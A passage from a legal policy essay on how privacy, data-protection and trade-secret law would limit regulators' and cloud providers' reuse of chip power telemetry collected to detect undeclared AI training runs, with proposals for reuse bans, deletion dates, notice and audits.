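The government argued that such a short period revealed little. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that officials who choose a few hours from an all-encompassing database still have the whole database to choose from. The same reasoning applies to a regulator that requests one day of chip readings from a three-year archive.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as a two-part test in which a judge would consider how sensitive the data is and whether the customer shared it because it wanted the provider to use it. The second part favours a cloud tenant, whose readings are a by-product of renting a chip. Phone companies also kept location records for their own business, and that did not defeat Carpenter's claim. The first part is harder for the tenant, because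 a company's power draw is far less intimate than the trips to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer that concerned the Court.

National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* argues that businesses and individuals now have stronger grounds to resist demands for digital records. That may prove right, but the holding concerns a person's movements, so a corporate tenant probably still can't count on constitutional protection for NVML counters. The argument for protection is stronger for records that reveal when a particular person used a model and what they may have asked it.

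The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies that offer storage or processing to the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. To demand most records beyond basic account details, the government needs at least a court order based on specific facts. But the act lets providers give those records, as opposed to the contents of communications, to private parties, so a customer worried about a competitor getting them has to rely on its contract.

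Google's response to these demands may have protected its users more than the ruling did. In July 2025 it moved location histories from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

### Power data in Sacramento

Without a firm limit on reuse, power readings can be used for policing. For more than a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a publicly owned electricity company in California, worked with police to search customers' smart-meter data for homes that might be growing cannabis. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that represented the people who sued, the searches required no suspicion of any particular household. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the utility sent police more than 33,000 tips. The utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump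 or a large house could explain high use. The threshold for suspicion still fell over the years from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014.

The Sacramento County Superior Court (2026) granted the petition in part in November 2025 and entered judgment in January. It ended Sacramento's electricity surveillance programme under a state privacy statute that bars utilities from disclosing customers' electricity data, with narrow exceptions. The utility could not rely on the exception for investigations. Techdirt's *Victory! Court Ends Dragnet Electricity Surveillance Program In Sacramento* explains that, in the court's view, police investigate particular crimes and suspects, but this programme had treated all 650,000 customers as suspects.

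The customers won because a legislature had written a specific rule about electricity data. No such rule exists for chip telemetry, and courts are divided about other large collections of records on lawful activity. *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026) describes a federal ruling against licence-plate readers and a California trial court's dismissal of a challenge to San Jose's warrantless searches of its plate data.

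### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about people who can be identified, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a changing internet address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of learning who used it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the same court accepted that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for the party that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

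Power readings from 10,000 chips serving millions of users would rarely count as personal data under the GDPR, because nobody could connect a reading to a person. Readings from a server that only one doctor uses might count, since they show when she was working. The provider, which knows her name, would then be handling personal data even if the regulator, which sees only a code for the machine, was not. Linking many customers' jobs across providers makes people easier to identify, so the GDPR is more likely to apply.

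Where the GDPR applies, two of its principles limit reuse. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and not use it later in a way incompatible with them. Compatibility depends on the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and any safeguards. Using maintenance logs to report a customer to a regulator would probably fail that test. Storage limitation forbids keeping data in identifiable form longer than its purpose requires, although the GDPR sets no fixed period. As an exception to both limits, EU or national law can authorise a new use if it is necessary and proportionate.

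In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice limited a law on automated screening of airline passengers. At least five of every six people the screening identified in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. The court let the screening continue only if an official reviews each match individually and authorities keep records for no more than six months on passengers who show no connection to terrorism or serious crime. The case is probably the closest European parallel to monitoring a mostly lawful population, though the court was protecting travellers, not companies.

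Companies can invoke the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found that French officials had violated the rights of construction companies by raiding their offices without a judge's prior approval. The court has also said that states may have more latitude to interfere with business premises than with homes.

### Trade secrets

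For most AI operators, trade-secret law covers more of what telemetry could expose than privacy law does. American and EU law both protect information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An unreleased model's architecture would normally qualify, and the schedule of a training programme might too.

Trade-secret law protects less against inference than against theft. Both systems generally allow people to work out a secret by studying something they lawfully possess, unless a contract or other duty forbids it. A provider could argue that it did this if it used its own power readings to identify a tenant's model. Trade-secret law also allows governments to require disclosure, and the main American statute does not prohibit otherwise lawful government activity. Once a federal agency has the information, another statute makes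 it a crime for the agency's employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

An explicit promise of confidentiality can strengthen an operator's legal position. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had given test data to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data submitted under a statutory guarantee of confidentiality, but not for data submitted without one. Operators therefore have good reason to want the guarantee in the monitoring law rather than in an agency's guidance.

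### Banks as a precedent

Banks already report on their own customers. Under U.S. rules, a bank must generally file a suspicious activity report when a transaction of at least $5,000 gives it reason to suspect a crime. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report and forbids it to tell the customer. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, or more than 12,000 a day, according to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that receives them.

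Few of the reports banks file seem to lead to further investigation. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports. Among the banks that tracked outcomes, a median of 4% of reports drew a follow-up from law enforcement. That figure understates how much the reports are used, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. Even so, the banks themselves dismissed about 96% of their alerts.

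Firms have an incentive to over-report. A firm that wants to minimise its costs will report a customer whenever the chance of a violation, multiplied by the penalty for missing it, exceeds the cost of filing. If a compute provider pays $200 to file a report and expects to lose $1 million if it overlooks a hidden run, it should report any customer whose chance of a violation is above one in 5,000. In the earlier example of 100,000 lawful jobs, about one flag in 310 was correct, so the provider would report every flagged customer without checking any of them.

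Secrecy makes the mistakes hard to correct. A bank customer whose account closes after several reports may never learn why or get a chance to explain the transactions. A cloud customer could lose access to chips in the same way. Secrecy is also less necessary for compute, because a large training run lasts for weeks, while money can leave an account in minutes.

### Writing limits into a monitoring law

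A monitoring law should state that the data may be used only to find out whether an operator carried out restricted training without the required permission or report. This limit should bind the provider's own sales and research staff, because the Stored Communications Act and trade-secret law leave much of their use to contract. Officials could not use the data to enforce unrelated rules. Someone checking customers under the American remote access rule, for instance, could not search the training monitor's archive for Chinese-owned tenants. As in *McKnight*, a court could exclude evidence that officials obtained by violating this limit. The law should also fix the alarm threshold publicly, so that officials can't quietly lower it as Sacramento's utility did.

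Each kind of record needs its own deletion date, which must also apply to the provider's maintenance copies. Raw readings could be deleted immediately and daily verdicts after a few months, but a running total of undeclared training would have to be kept for about as long as the longest run the regulator hopes to catch, perhaps a year or two. Records behind a disputed alarm would be kept until the dispute was resolved.

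Operators should receive notice of an alarm within days, with the time, the chips involved and the reason. If investigators fear that an operator will destroy evidence, a judge could approve a short delay in notice while the provider preserves the relevant records. Before a provider suspends a customer or hands over code, the operator should be able to appeal to someone independent of both the provider and the regulator, as the Court required for hotels in *Patel*. An emergency exception could allow immediate suspension when a very large run is under way, followed by a hearing within a few days.

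Outside auditors would check whether records are deleted and who has searched them. They should also publish the number of alarms and the share that led to a confirmed violation. Banks rarely learn what became of the reports they file, so they have little basis for filing fewer. If only one alarm in several hundred were confirmed, providers could raise their thresholds, and legislators could ask whether the remaining alarms were worth the intrusion.

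A later legislature could repeal any of these limits, including the ban on reuse. It could then open the existing archive to new purposes, but it could not recover readings that the monitor had already erased.
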